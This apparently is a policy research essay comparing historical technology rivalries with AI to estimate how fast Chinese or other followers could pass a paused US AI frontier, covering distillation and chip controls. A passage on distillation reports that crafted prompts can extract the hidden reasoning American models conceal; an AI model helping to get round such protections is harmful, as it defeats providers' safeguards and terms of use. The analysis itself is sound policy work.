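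CERN, a European laboratory near Geneva, was already planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It was designed to reach 14 TeV, about a third of the SSC's energy, in a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN had dug for an earlier machine. CERN's member countries did not approve the collider until December 1994, and two years later they agreed to build it in a single stage. CERN switched it on in September 2008, but a fault damaged magnets within days. *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) dates the real start of operations to early 2010, at about half the design energy.

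Even at half its design energy, the LHC was more than three times as powerful as the Tevatron, the best American machine. A follower had therefore taken the lead about sixteen years after the SSC was cancelled. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. The SSC's planners had expected to open it around 2000, so the cancellation may have delayed the discovery by about a decade.

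The LHC could find the Higgs with much less energy than the SSC would have had, partly because it produces more collisions. Protons are made of smaller particles, and when two protons collide, usually only one particle from each is involved in the hardest impact. Most of these particles carry a small fraction of their proton's energy, but a few carry a large one. More proton collisions therefore produce more of the rare impacts between high-energy particles. The LHC's design called for ten times the SSC's collision rate. *The LHC Timeline* (2017) describes how CERN used this trade-off to persuade Europeans that a cheaper, lower-energy machine was still worth building.

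The Higgs also turned out to be light enough for a smaller collider to find. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb argue in *Tunnel Visions* (2015) that an American machine of 20 TeV or less would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the particle long before CERN did. They think American physicists risked everything on a project that was too ambitious.

In the 33 years since the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, no country has started building a collider as powerful. CERN has studied a 100 TeV successor to the Large Hadron Collider. China has proposed a 100-kilometre ring but left it out of its five-year plan for 2026–2030.

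### How the SSC helped its rival twice

The American proposal for the SSC prompted CERN to start serious work on the LHC, and the SSC's cancellation probably led to the LHC's approval. The best evidence is *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (Riordan, 2010), an interview with the physicist who became CERN's director-general in January 1994. People at CERN had talked since the 1970s about putting a proton collider in the tunnel, but Llewellyn Smith says they did no serious work on it until Americans proposed the SSC in 1983. He also doubted that the LHC could go ahead if the United States built its much more powerful machine.

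The cancellation removed that problem and brought CERN new partners. Within days, physicists around the world were asking their international committee to respond, according to *The International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA)* (2018). The committee urged CERN to find a way for non-member countries to join. The United States eventually contributed about $500 million, including about $200 million for the accelerator. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb think that money from the United States and other non-members let CERN build the full 14 TeV machine immediately instead of starting with a weaker one.

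CERN had budget problems too, as the LHC's cost rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan and colleagues attribute the LHC's survival to CERN's experienced staff and its governing council, which protected the project from annual budget fights. The tunnel may have mattered even more. *FCC-ee* (2019), a paper about a possible successor, says the LHC would probably never have happened without the tunnel.

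### Supersonic airliners

Europe started work on a supersonic airliner before the United States did, when Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963, one day after the airline Pan American revealed plans to buy six Concordes. The Americans wanted a better aircraft, even if it came later. Boeing's design was meant to carry about 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, while Concorde carried about 100 at twice the speed of sound.

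*The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how American officials argued over the threat from Europe. The Federal Aviation Agency, which ran the American supersonic transport programme, kept warning that Concorde was on schedule and could take the market. The CIA expected delays. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who led the president's advisory committee, thought a European lead of two or three years would not matter because the American aircraft would be better.

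The sceptics were right that Concorde would be late. Its builders had promised service by 1971 or 1972, but it carried its first paying passengers in January 1976. The officials most worried about Concorde were often those who needed money for its American rival. AI companies and politicians likewise have reasons to stress China's progress when they want lighter regulation or tighter export controls, so their claims are worth checking against independent measurements.

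In January 1966 the economist Stephen Enke, one of McNamara's advisers, flew to Paris and London to discuss slowing the American and European supersonic airliner programmes in proportion, so that neither would gain on the other. He found the British reluctant to continue but resigned to it, and thought the time was right for a deal. Then someone leaked his ideas to the British press, the Federal Aviation Agency opposed them, and the programmes remained separate.

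Both houses of Congress voted against further funding for the supersonic transport (SST) in March 1971, after the United States had spent about $1 billion on it. In *Clipped Wings* (1982), Horwitch credits the defeat to a grass-roots movement of environmentalists and other opponents. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* says that the final debates were almost entirely about whether the aircraft made economic sense. The two accounts are compatible, since protesters could have made the SST a national issue and its poor finances could have lost it the remaining votes. Najeeb Halaby, who had led the campaign to start the programme, later concluded that it would have been a financial disaster.

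Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had flown by then, and their governments continued both programs. The Tu-144 began passenger flights in November 1977, but the Soviet Union withdrew it within a year, after an in-flight fire and a fatal emergency landing. Concorde flew until 2003. Neither matched the speed or size of the planned American aircraft.

No American airline bought Concorde, even after the end of the SST in 1971 left them no American aircraft to wait for. In December 1966 the president of TWA had told McNamara's committee that the airline would have to buy Concorde if the American aircraft fell more than about 18 months behind. But TWA and Pan American both gave up their options in January 1973, and only the national airlines of Britain and France ever bought Concorde.

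Concorde was a poor investment. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, it burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747. Pan American's president had described his Concorde orders as a kind of insurance against delays to the American SST. An airline had less need for that insurance once none of its American competitors was going to fly supersonically.

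Britain and France continued for political reasons. The French government wanted to show its technical competence, while the British government feared that France would veto Britain's entry into the European Common Market if Britain pulled out. The programme cost the two countries over $4 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study for Congress. They considered a larger, more economical second version but never built it. By 1980, British and French manufacturers thought a successor was too risky, for the same reasons American manufacturers did.

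### Breeder reactors

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes by turning the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly can't burn, into plutonium. In the early 1970s many governments expected uranium to become scarce. The United States planned a 350-megawatt demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee. President Carter opposed the plant because plutonium can also be used in weapons. The plant's estimated cost rose to several billion dollars, and the Senate ended the project in October 1983.

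Other countries had already gone further. France's 250-megawatt Phénix had been producing electricity since 1973, and the Soviet Union's BN-600, much larger than Clinch River, since 1980. France was also building Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt reactor that began supplying electricity in 1986. It is still the most powerful breeder ever built, but it was shut down for long periods, and in 1997 the French government decided to close it.

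Japan and Germany had even less success. Japan's 280-megawatt Monju reactor first supplied electricity in August 1995 and leaked sodium, its coolant, that December. It barely ran again before the government gave up on it in 2016. Germany finished a 327-megawatt reactor at Kalkar but never switched it on.

Russia continued its breeder reactor program. It still runs the BN-600 and connected the larger BN-800 to the grid in 2015. Breeders have not displaced ordinary reactors, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and breeders are expensive to build.

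The American cancellation in 1983 seems to have had little effect on the French and Japanese breeder programs. Both countries wanted breeders because they had little fuel of their own, and that hadn't changed. They later ran into the same problem as the Americans, because breeders were expensive and the uranium shortage they were meant to solve never came.

### The Moon after Apollo

American astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972. NASA had already cancelled three further landings to save money. The Soviet Union had a rival programme based on the N1, a rocket about as large as the American Saturn V. All four N1 test flights failed between February 1969 and November 1972.

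The Soviet leadership suspended its Moon rocket programme in May 1974, even though engineers were preparing an improved rocket for another flight, and later cancelled the programme. Soviet cosmonauts concentrated on space stations. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon. China aims to do so by 2030, about six decades after the first American landing.

Soviet leaders approved a crewed Moon landing in 1964, largely to beat the Americans. Once Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, they could at best finish second, so Apollo's success probably hurt the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, more than Apollo's end did. The N1's repeated failures would have made it hard to justify in any case. Still, the Soviet retreat shows that a follower can lose interest when the rivalry behind its programme ends.

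Rivalry can also keep a leader investing. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) observes that the end of the Cold War weakened national prestige as a motive for American politicians to fund large science projects. The SSC lost its funding less than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What followers finished and what they never started

| American project | Foreign programme at the time | Did it continue? | Time to reach the American plan | Did it go further? |
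|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, ended 1971 | Concorde and the Tu-144, both flying | Yes, in service until 2003 and 1978 | Passenger service after 5 years; planned speed and size never reached | No |
| Moon landings, ended 1972 | Soviet N1, in testing | Until 1974 | Not reached | No |
| Clinch River breeder, ended 1983 | Phénix and BN-600, both running; Superphénix under construction | Yes, and Russia's continues today | Passed three years earlier | Yes, but without commercial success |
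| Super Collider, ended 1993 | LHC, planned but not approved | Yes | Higgs boson after 19 years; planned energy never reached | No |

How often followers carried the frontier forward depends on whether we compare their projects with what the United States had planned or with what it had built. Only the foreign breeders surpassed the American plans. In three of the four cases, followers went beyond what the United States had built: the LHC eventually surpassed the Tevatron, Concorde was faster than any American airliner, and foreign breeders were larger than any in the United States. The second comparison is better for AI, because a paused frontier would consist of models that already exist.

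Other countries mainly went on to finish projects they had already started or planned. None of these programmes began because the Americans had stopped, and only the LHC clearly benefited from the end of an American rival. Concorde gained no customers, the breeder programmes carried on much as before, and the N1 had lost much of its purpose when Apollo succeeded.

Followers had much more trouble building the next generation. Britain and France never replaced Concorde. France dropped a later breeder design in 2019, and CERN has not begun to build a successor to the LHC. Russia's BN-800 is an exception, but it came 35 years after the BN-600. Finishing an existing project usually costs less than starting the next one, and its supporters can point to the money already spent, while supporters of a new project have to justify its whole cost.

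Four well-known cases are too few to give reliable odds. They are also biased towards bad investments, because governments are more likely to cancel projects that aren't worth the money. A technology that was a bad investment for the United States was probably a bad one for other countries too. They might have gone much further with a technology that was worth the money.

### Why AI followers are more likely to continue

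AI is much more like a technology that brings in money. Its developers already sell to large numbers of people and businesses, whereas Concorde's builders could not find customers even after their American competitor was cancelled. A company that overtook paused US labs could start selling its better model immediately, without waiting a decade for a return.

The reason for stopping would also be different. Congress ended the SST after many members concluded that it wasn't worth building. The leading labs would stop because their models were becoming too powerful to control, and followers would learn from this that the technology works. Some followers might take the danger seriously, but others might see a chance to get ahead.

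Concorde shows how a follower can underrate a hazard. The British and French largely discounted the sonic boom, the shock wave that reaches the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path. American rules then barred Concorde from flying supersonically over the United States, which removed part of its potential market. The US government could similarly keep unsafe foreign models out of its own market, but a Chinese developer would still have customers at home, and open-weight models are hard to block once anyone can download them.

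AI also has no obvious finish line. The Soviet Union had little prestige to gain by landing on the Moon second, but a second-best AI model is still useful, and if the leading labs paused, others would have a chance to overtake them.

If the leading US labs slowed down, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies would be working on frontier AI separately, so no single vote or engineering failure could end all their work. By contrast, the Soviet Moon landing depended on one rocket, and Congress could end the Superconducting Super Collider by refusing one appropriation.

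### Why they may find it harder to go further

AI followers depend more on the leader than most of these earlier rivals did. Britain and France designed Concorde themselves and powered it with a British engine. CERN had its own tunnel and accelerator experts. Chinese AI labs still draw on American chips, ideas and model outputs, and a pause would leave them no new American models to learn from.

The United States would also treat Chinese AI developers very differently from how it treated CERN. It sent CERN money, equipment and physicists after cancelling the SSC, its own rival project, but its export controls now limit Chinese companies' computing power. Those controls don't apply to American companies such as Meta and SpaceX, so an American follower would be in a position more like CERN's, with access to the hardware and people that the leaders no longer used.

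The LHC suggests that a follower can make up for weaker equipment. CERN accepted lower energy and compensated with more collisions, much as Chinese labs compensate for a shortage of chips with more efficient training. But the LHC needed to reach only one fixed target, the Higgs boson, which happened to be within its range. An AI developer carrying the frontier forward has to keep improving its models, which takes ever more computing power.

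The timescales in these cases don't transfer to AI. CERN needed sixteen years to pass the Tevatron because it still had to get its machine approved and built. Chinese developers already sell models that are several months behind the frontier, so their starting position is more like that of the foreign breeder programmes in 1983. They also release new models every few months, and would therefore have to find the money for the next generation much sooner than CERN or Concorde's builders did.

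## Followers that copied, leapt ahead or overtook

Leaders usually keep going, so a follower can't count on a cancelled project to let it catch up. It can copy the leader's design, try a different one, or improve the leader's technology faster than the leader does. The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers and stayed at least six years behind. Japan tried to develop a new kind of computer in the 1980s, but almost no one bought it. Japanese memory-chip makers and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC overtook American companies by improving the same technology faster. TSMC's case is the closest to a slowdown in AI, because it passed Intel while Intel's progress had stalled.

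### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

Soviet computing started close to the frontier. In 1951 the Soviet Union became the first country in continental Europe with a working stored-program electronic computer, two years after Britain built the world's first. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains that Soviet planners at the time wanted computers mainly for scientific calculations, while American companies found a huge market for machines to handle business records.

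In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting them. IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers by 1970. The nearest Soviet equivalent was the Ural family, whose models were only partly compatible. Przhijalkovskiy, in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, counts 325 Ural computers.

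The Soviet Union copied IBM's design mainly for the software, according to a history by Przhijalkovskiy, who later became chief designer of the copies. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended the design so that Soviet users could run existing programs. Two years later Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet Union had about as much software as the United States had in 1960. Przhijalkovskiy writes that Soviet researchers found that programs for IBM's design took up a third to two thirds as much memory as similar programs for leading Soviet machines.

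Some engineers preferred a similar design from Britain's ICL or Germany's Siemens, both of which were willing to help. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural, was still arguing for this in late summer 1969. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design work, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the government never found the foreign currency for a licence. It chose IBM's design in December 1969. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a Soviet official had leaked the plan about five years earlier, so the debate may have used up much of the time copying was supposed to save.

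### How to copy a computer without its parts

The Soviet Union and five East European allies built a series of computers called ES, or Ryad. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, describe it as effectively a reverse engineering of IBM's System/360. A year later, Goodman explained more precisely that the engineers had copied what IBM's computers did but not their parts. The ES computers used the same instructions and data formats as IBM's, so they could run IBM's programs, but their circuits were different.

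The designers disagree about how much IBM material they had. Przhijalkovskiy recalls a lack of proper documents and working machines. Levin considers the documentation fairly complete and says Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. Both could be right, since a manual for programmers explains what a computer does but not how to build it. Some of the allies also bought System/360 computers legally. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, had helped more than studying the hardware.

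The difficulty was getting Soviet circuits to behave like IBM's. Many System/360 models carry out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, which control the paths between circuits and have to match the circuits' speed. The ES engineers used a different type of circuit from IBM, so IBM's microcode was practically useless to them and they had to write their own. The CIA suspected that they first tried to use IBM's microcode anyway in the first model, the ES-1020, and that this contributed to its early failures.

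The chips were another problem. The ES-1020 and ES-1030 used a Soviet version of a Texas Instruments series. According to the CIA, the factories apparently tried to copy the American circuits exactly, but ran into production problems and added a transistor to reach a comparable speed.

The table pairs the ES models with the closest IBM machines, using Przhijalkovskiy's dates for the end of development. Bulk deliveries often came later.

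| ES model | Development finished | Closest IBM computer | First deliveries | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 1971 | System/360 Model 30 | 1965 | 6 years |
| ES-1030 | 1972 | System/360 Model 40 | 1965 | 7 years |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 1973 | System/360 Model 50 | 1965 | 8 years |
| ES-1050 | 1973 | System/360 Model 65 | 1965 | 8 years |
| ES-1035 and ES-1060 | 1977 | System/370 family | 1971 | 6 years |
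| ES-1045 and ES-1055 | 1978 | System/370 family | 1971 | 7 years |

The second generation of ES computers looks slightly better than it was. Its most important new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has. IBM introduced it to the System/370 in 1972, and the CIA doubted that any ES computer would fully support it before mid-1980. Adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

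The lag then grew. The last large model, the ES-1181, passed its tests in 1995 but implemented only part of a design that IBM had introduced in the early 1980s.

### Why the copies never caught up

Chips explain much of the lag. In 1974 Polish engineers finished the ES-1032, which used genuine Texas Instruments chips and more modern memory. Its processor, memory and data channels fit in one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. The computers shared an architecture, so Przhijalkovskiy attributes the difference to better components. Soviet rules banned foreign chips that had no domestic equivalent. IBM was interested in cooperating in the mid-1970s, but the US government would not approve it, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

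The engineers also copied ideas that Americans were giving up. For the ES-1050 they chose circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western publications had praised such boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits because they had found that extra layers caused too many defects. The CIA thought Soviet engineers might have missed this change of opinion. A follower that relies on publications can easily read about a promising technique and never learn that it failed.

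Soviet customers had little influence either. A factory's most important target might be the number of processors it built, Goodman writes, so managers had no reason to care whether the processors worked well. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. American customers could switch suppliers, and their demands led to many of the industry's technical advances. Without that pressure, Goodman thought, the Soviet leadership had little choice but to wait and see what the United States did next.

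Copying supplied ordinary users fairly well. Soviet and Bulgarian factories built almost 17,000 ES computers, and by 1979 the series made up 72% of all Soviet computers. It replaced the Ural and Minsk lines but not the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer designed in the mid-1960s. Factories made 454 BESM-6s by 1983, and the institute that designed it went on to design the Elbrus supercomputers. In 1989, as funding dried up, the chip factory Micron began making its most advanced logic chips only for Elbrus, which delayed the ES-1181.

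The Soviet Union's own computer designs were behind too, so the decision to copy IBM does not fully explain its lag. The BESM-6 was much less powerful than America's CDC 6600, which came out in 1964. Other companies also did far better with IBM's design. Amdahl, an American firm founded by one of System/360's chief designers, and its Japanese partner Fujitsu built computers that ran IBM's software. According to Przhijalkovskiy, from 1976 they used a denser kind of logic chip that IBM's own machines did not yet have. Unlike the Soviet Union, they had modern factories and customers who could choose between them and IBM.

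### Japan's bet on a different computer

In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year programme to build what it called the Fifth Generation of computers. A programmer would give the machine facts and rules, and it would work out what followed from them. For example, given that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule about grandparents, it could conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Hard problems involve many possible chains of reasoning, so the designers wanted hundreds of processors to explore them at once. They hoped this would lead to computers that could understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

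A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project with researchers on loan from companies and national laboratories. It had more than 100 staff and a budget of $40 million in the mid-1980s, according to a book from the National Academies Press. The project cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million, over the whole decade. By comparison, IBM spent almost $1.4 billion a year on research and development in the late 1970s.

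By 1992 ICOT and its partners had built five types of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, along with a programming language and an operating system. One of the project's programs proved new results in algebra, but almost no one bought the machines.

Ordinary processors had improved too fast. A specialised computer takes years to design, and its speed advantage starts shrinking as soon as the design is fixed. Makers of general-purpose chips sold millions and spent part of the revenue on the next generation. From the mid-1980s those chips became roughly 50% faster every year, so a specialised machine that started out ten times as fast would lose its advantage within six years. After 1992 ICOT's researchers adapted their software to run on ordinary computers. The underlying approach to AI also declined, because writing down enough facts and rules by hand proved harder than letting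 computers learn from data.

In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) consider the spread of knowledge the project's most important benefit. They also think borrowing researchers was a good way around Japan's rigid job market, but doubt that the project should be a model for others.

Foreign governments took the project very seriously while it was still a plan, years before anyone could know whether the machines would work. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that official delegations came home from its launch conference thinking that Japan might lead the world in computer products. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT research programme, and Britain with Alvey. The project also inspired the US Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and spent $1 billion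 over ten years, more than twice what the Japanese project cost.

### How Japanese companies took over memory chips

In the same decade, Japanese companies overtook American ones in dynamic memory chips (DRAM), which hold the data a computer is working on. Intel had introduced the first successful DRAM chip in 1970, and American companies at first held nearly the whole market. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985 because it could no longer compete with the Japanese companies.

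Makers of DRAM, a type of memory chip, knew what to build next because each generation held four times as much data as the one before. They competed to manufacture it cheaply with few defects. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked on manufacturing methods in a joint programme, with the government paying about two fifths of the cost. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that the memory chips it bought from Japanese companies failed far less often than those it bought from American ones. Japanese companies soon had most of the market for the next generation, the 64-kilobit chip.

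Japanese chipmakers could buy American manufacturing equipment until Japanese suppliers such as Nikon caught up. Most also made computers or telephone equipment, so they were customers for their own chips. Cheap bank loans helped them build factories during downturns, when American companies were cutting back. They therefore overtook the American leaders, who were still trying hard to stay ahead.

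Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Toshiba worked on both memory chips and the Fifth Generation project, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In memory chips they had an obvious next step and customers waiting for it, but the Fifth Generation project had neither.

### How TSMC passed Intel

For decades Intel led the world in making fast logic chips. In 2012 it started selling chips with fin-shaped transistors, which leak less current than flat ones. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, followed in 2015.

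Intel planned to begin its next major step, the 10-nanometre process, in 2016. But too many of the chips had defects, so Intel postponed the process to 2017, then postponed it again, and shipped only a few of the chips in 2018. (Such names are now labels rather than measurements, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process packs transistors about as tightly as Intel's 10-nanometre one.)

| Step | Intel | TSMC |
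|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistors | 2012 | 2015 |
| Intel's 10-nanometre process and TSMC's equivalent | 2019, planned for 2016 | 2018 |
| The generation after that | 2023 | 2020 |

If Intel had kept to its plan, it would have been about two years ahead of TSMC. Instead, it slipped by three years and ended up one year behind. TSMC only had to keep to its own schedule to overtake Intel, and if a leader paused for longer than its lead, a follower could overtake it in the same way.

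Intel had tried to do too much at once. It wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, but the extreme ultraviolet machines that print very fine patterns weren't ready. It had to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which left more room for errors. TSMC also used older machines at first but took smaller steps, with a 10-nanometre process in 2017 and a 7-nanometre one in 2018. It started using the extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019.

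By then TSMC had the customers, money, equipment and expertise it needed to lead. Apple had been a major customer since 2014. Smartphones were outselling personal computers, Intel's main market, by more than five to one, and the phone business helped TSMC invest about $10 billion a year. TSMC bought equipment from the same suppliers as Intel, and both companies had helped fund the development of the ultraviolet machines. TSMC had been improving its manufacturing since 1987, and its chief technology officer from 2001 to 2004 was Chenming Hu, whose group in California invented the fin-shaped transistor.

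TSMC then had no leader to follow, but it reached the next generation in 2020 and the one after that at the end of 2022. This is good evidence that a follower can take over completely. But equipment makers did much of the research and sold the results to anyone allowed to buy them. Intel also never chose to slow down, and it spent heavily throughout, so its delay gives only a rough idea of how a deliberate pause would go.

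### What the followers that overtook had

Followers that overtook the leader had three advantages over those that didn't: their own customers, their own knowledge of how to make the product, and access to the leader's tools.

| Follower | Leader's tools | Own customers | Own process knowledge | Overtook the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ES series | Very limited | Yes, but with little influence | Weak in chips | No |
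| Fifth Generation project | Yes | Almost none | Strong in chips, new to parallel logic machines | No |
| Japanese memory chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There are too few cases to tell which of the three matters most. They also reinforce one another, since customers pay for tools and using the tools builds knowledge. But they seem to matter more than whether a follower copies or invents. Fujitsu succeeded at copying IBM's design and at making memory chips, but its Fifth Generation machine failed to sell.

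### What Chinese AI developers have

Chinese AI developers get the kind of feedback from customers that the designers of the Soviet ES computers lacked. Alibaba's AI business is growing quickly, and dozens of rivals compete for the same users, who can switch suppliers much more easily than a Soviet factory could.

Chinese labs' access to the leader's tools is poor and getting worse. Like the ES engineers, they can study largely public designs but can't freely buy the best components. They also have to adapt software to domestic chips that behave differently from Nvidia's. They are still much better placed than the Soviet engineers were, because they already own many American chips and have trained large models on Chinese ones. However, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses.

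The most disputed point is whether Chinese labs have enough knowledge of their own. Some of their progress comes from distilling American models, which gives a follower some of the leader's results without all of its methods, much as IBM's software did for the Soviet Union. The best counterargument is that Chinese labs also publish original methods that others adopt. Besides its memory-saving design, DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO in 2024. A model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. This saves memory and computing because earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should be doing. Developers outside China soon adopted GRPO.

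Muon, an American method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was first shown to work on small models. In 2025 Moonshot modified it to keep training stable and used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Goodman could find no major practical contribution of this kind in Soviet computing of the late 1950s and early 1960s, so the comparison with the ES series does not hold on this point.

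Most of these Chinese methods make training or running a model cheaper. They are weaker evidence that a Chinese lab would find the next big change of direction, as OpenAI did with o1. TSMC's success suggests that a new leader may not need such a change for some years if the next steps are clear. One fairly clear step in AI is to train with more computing power, but computing power is what Chinese labs find hardest to get.

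Meta and SpaceX have all three advantages, but unlike TSMC, they have not kept pace with the leaders since their strongest releases. Moonshot and Z.ai were improving about as fast as the frontier in July 2026, before the latest chip restrictions. TSMC had both the pace and the tools when Intel got stuck, and no AI follower clearly has both today.

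## How soon a follower could pass a paused US frontier

If all US developers stopped, Chinese labs would probably need about a year to match the best American models. Getting six months' worth of progress beyond them could easily take another year. These estimates are much longer than the measured lag of about six months would suggest, because some Chinese progress depends on American labs continuing to advance. Nobody has measured how much, so the estimates are rough.

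### Why a six-month lag is not a six-month wait

In November, Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that China was far enough behind for US labs to slow down for a month or so without risking their lead. StanislavKrym's reply put the recent lag at six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a US model had first exceeded that score on 23 April.

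Moonshot might not pass a paused frontier in the seventh month, even though it trails by six, because that lag arose while both sides were advancing. A lab that progresses independently and one that relies entirely on the leader's advances could both trail by six months. If the leader paused, the first would soon pass it, while the second would stop too. Chinese labs are somewhere in between, and the length of the lag doesn't show where. Passing the paused frontier would also be harder than matching it, because no leader would be left to show which ideas work.

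Some forecasts have nevertheless been too pessimistic about China. In July, scaling01 expected the Chinese trend line to reach Claude Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, or January at the earliest. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. American labs were releasing new models the whole time, so this result is little evidence of how Moonshot would do without them, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that catching up will take a long time.

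### What American progress gives Chinese labs

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between Chinese and American models would look like if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which comes from domestic chips, researchers and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the help Chinese developers get from US models in their own work.

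Only some of this would end if American labs stopped their research.

| What Chinese labs get | After US labs pause |
|---|---|
| Outputs for distillation | Existing models still supply them, but they help less as Chinese models get better |
| Stolen or leaked methods | Old secrets can still leak, but the paused labs produce no new ones |
| Published ideas, and releases that show which ideas work | Universities and other developers continue, but the leading labs' releases stop |
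| Purchased training tasks | Vendors still sell them, though probably fewer new ones |
| US models as coding and research assistants | They remain useful but stop improving |
| Smuggled or rented chips | No direct effect |

Chip supply is therefore a separate issue from a pause. It strongly affects how fast a Chinese lab can move, but smuggled chips would work just as well during a US pause, and the US government could restrict the supply further without one.

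### How distillation works

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and often legitimate. Toner gives the example of Google, which distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distill American models through fake accounts, against the providers' terms.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train another. Suppose a lab wants its model to rewrite large programs in a different programming language. It can have an American model generate thousands of practice tasks, write step-by-step solutions, remove bad examples from the training data, and grade the attempts of the lab's own model. Grading is especially valuable here because only a very capable model can check whether a rewritten program still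 does everything the old one did.

American companies hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning to make distillation harder, but CNAS notes that carefully written prompts can still extract it. Distillation also saves chips, because the American model runs on American servers and the Chinese lab can use its own scarce chips for something else.

Toner explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but the developer still has to do the rest. A Chinese lab could keep distilling a paused American model until its own model was about as good. After that, it could use its own model as the teacher, and the American one would offer little except cheap computing.

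### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October, says that in June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. These are one company's allegations, and Anthropic has campaigned for tougher measures against its Chinese rivals. The figures may also understate the total, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects with its own models.

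The exchanges contain much more text than some training methods need. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI estimated that the examples DeepSeek's R1 learned to imitate totaled 6.4 billion tokens.

But the three companies' shares were uneven. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. If exchanges averaged the same length for each company, Moonshot got 32 to 85 billion tokens and DeepSeek got 1.4 to 3.8 billion, fewer than R1's examples alone contained.

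The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to which company has the best model. Moonshot built Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, yet Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax and more than eight times as many to Alibaba. The figures cover different periods and Moonshot may have been better at avoiding detection, so this is only weak evidence that distillation matters less than its scale suggests.

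The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. On SCSP's approximate chart of ECI scores, China was 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points behind that November. The gap was smallest more than a year before the Alibaba campaign. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate those from the effects of distillation.

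A proper experiment to measure how much distillation helps would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's strengths and weaknesses provide little evidence either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles, but this pattern could come from distillation or from a decision to spend scarce chips on skills that customers will pay for.

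CNAS still thinks the contribution is large, because companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly go to so much trouble if they gained little from it. Its best evidence is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently preferred to learn from the newer model, which suggests that followers gain more from a leader that keeps releasing better models than from one that has stopped.

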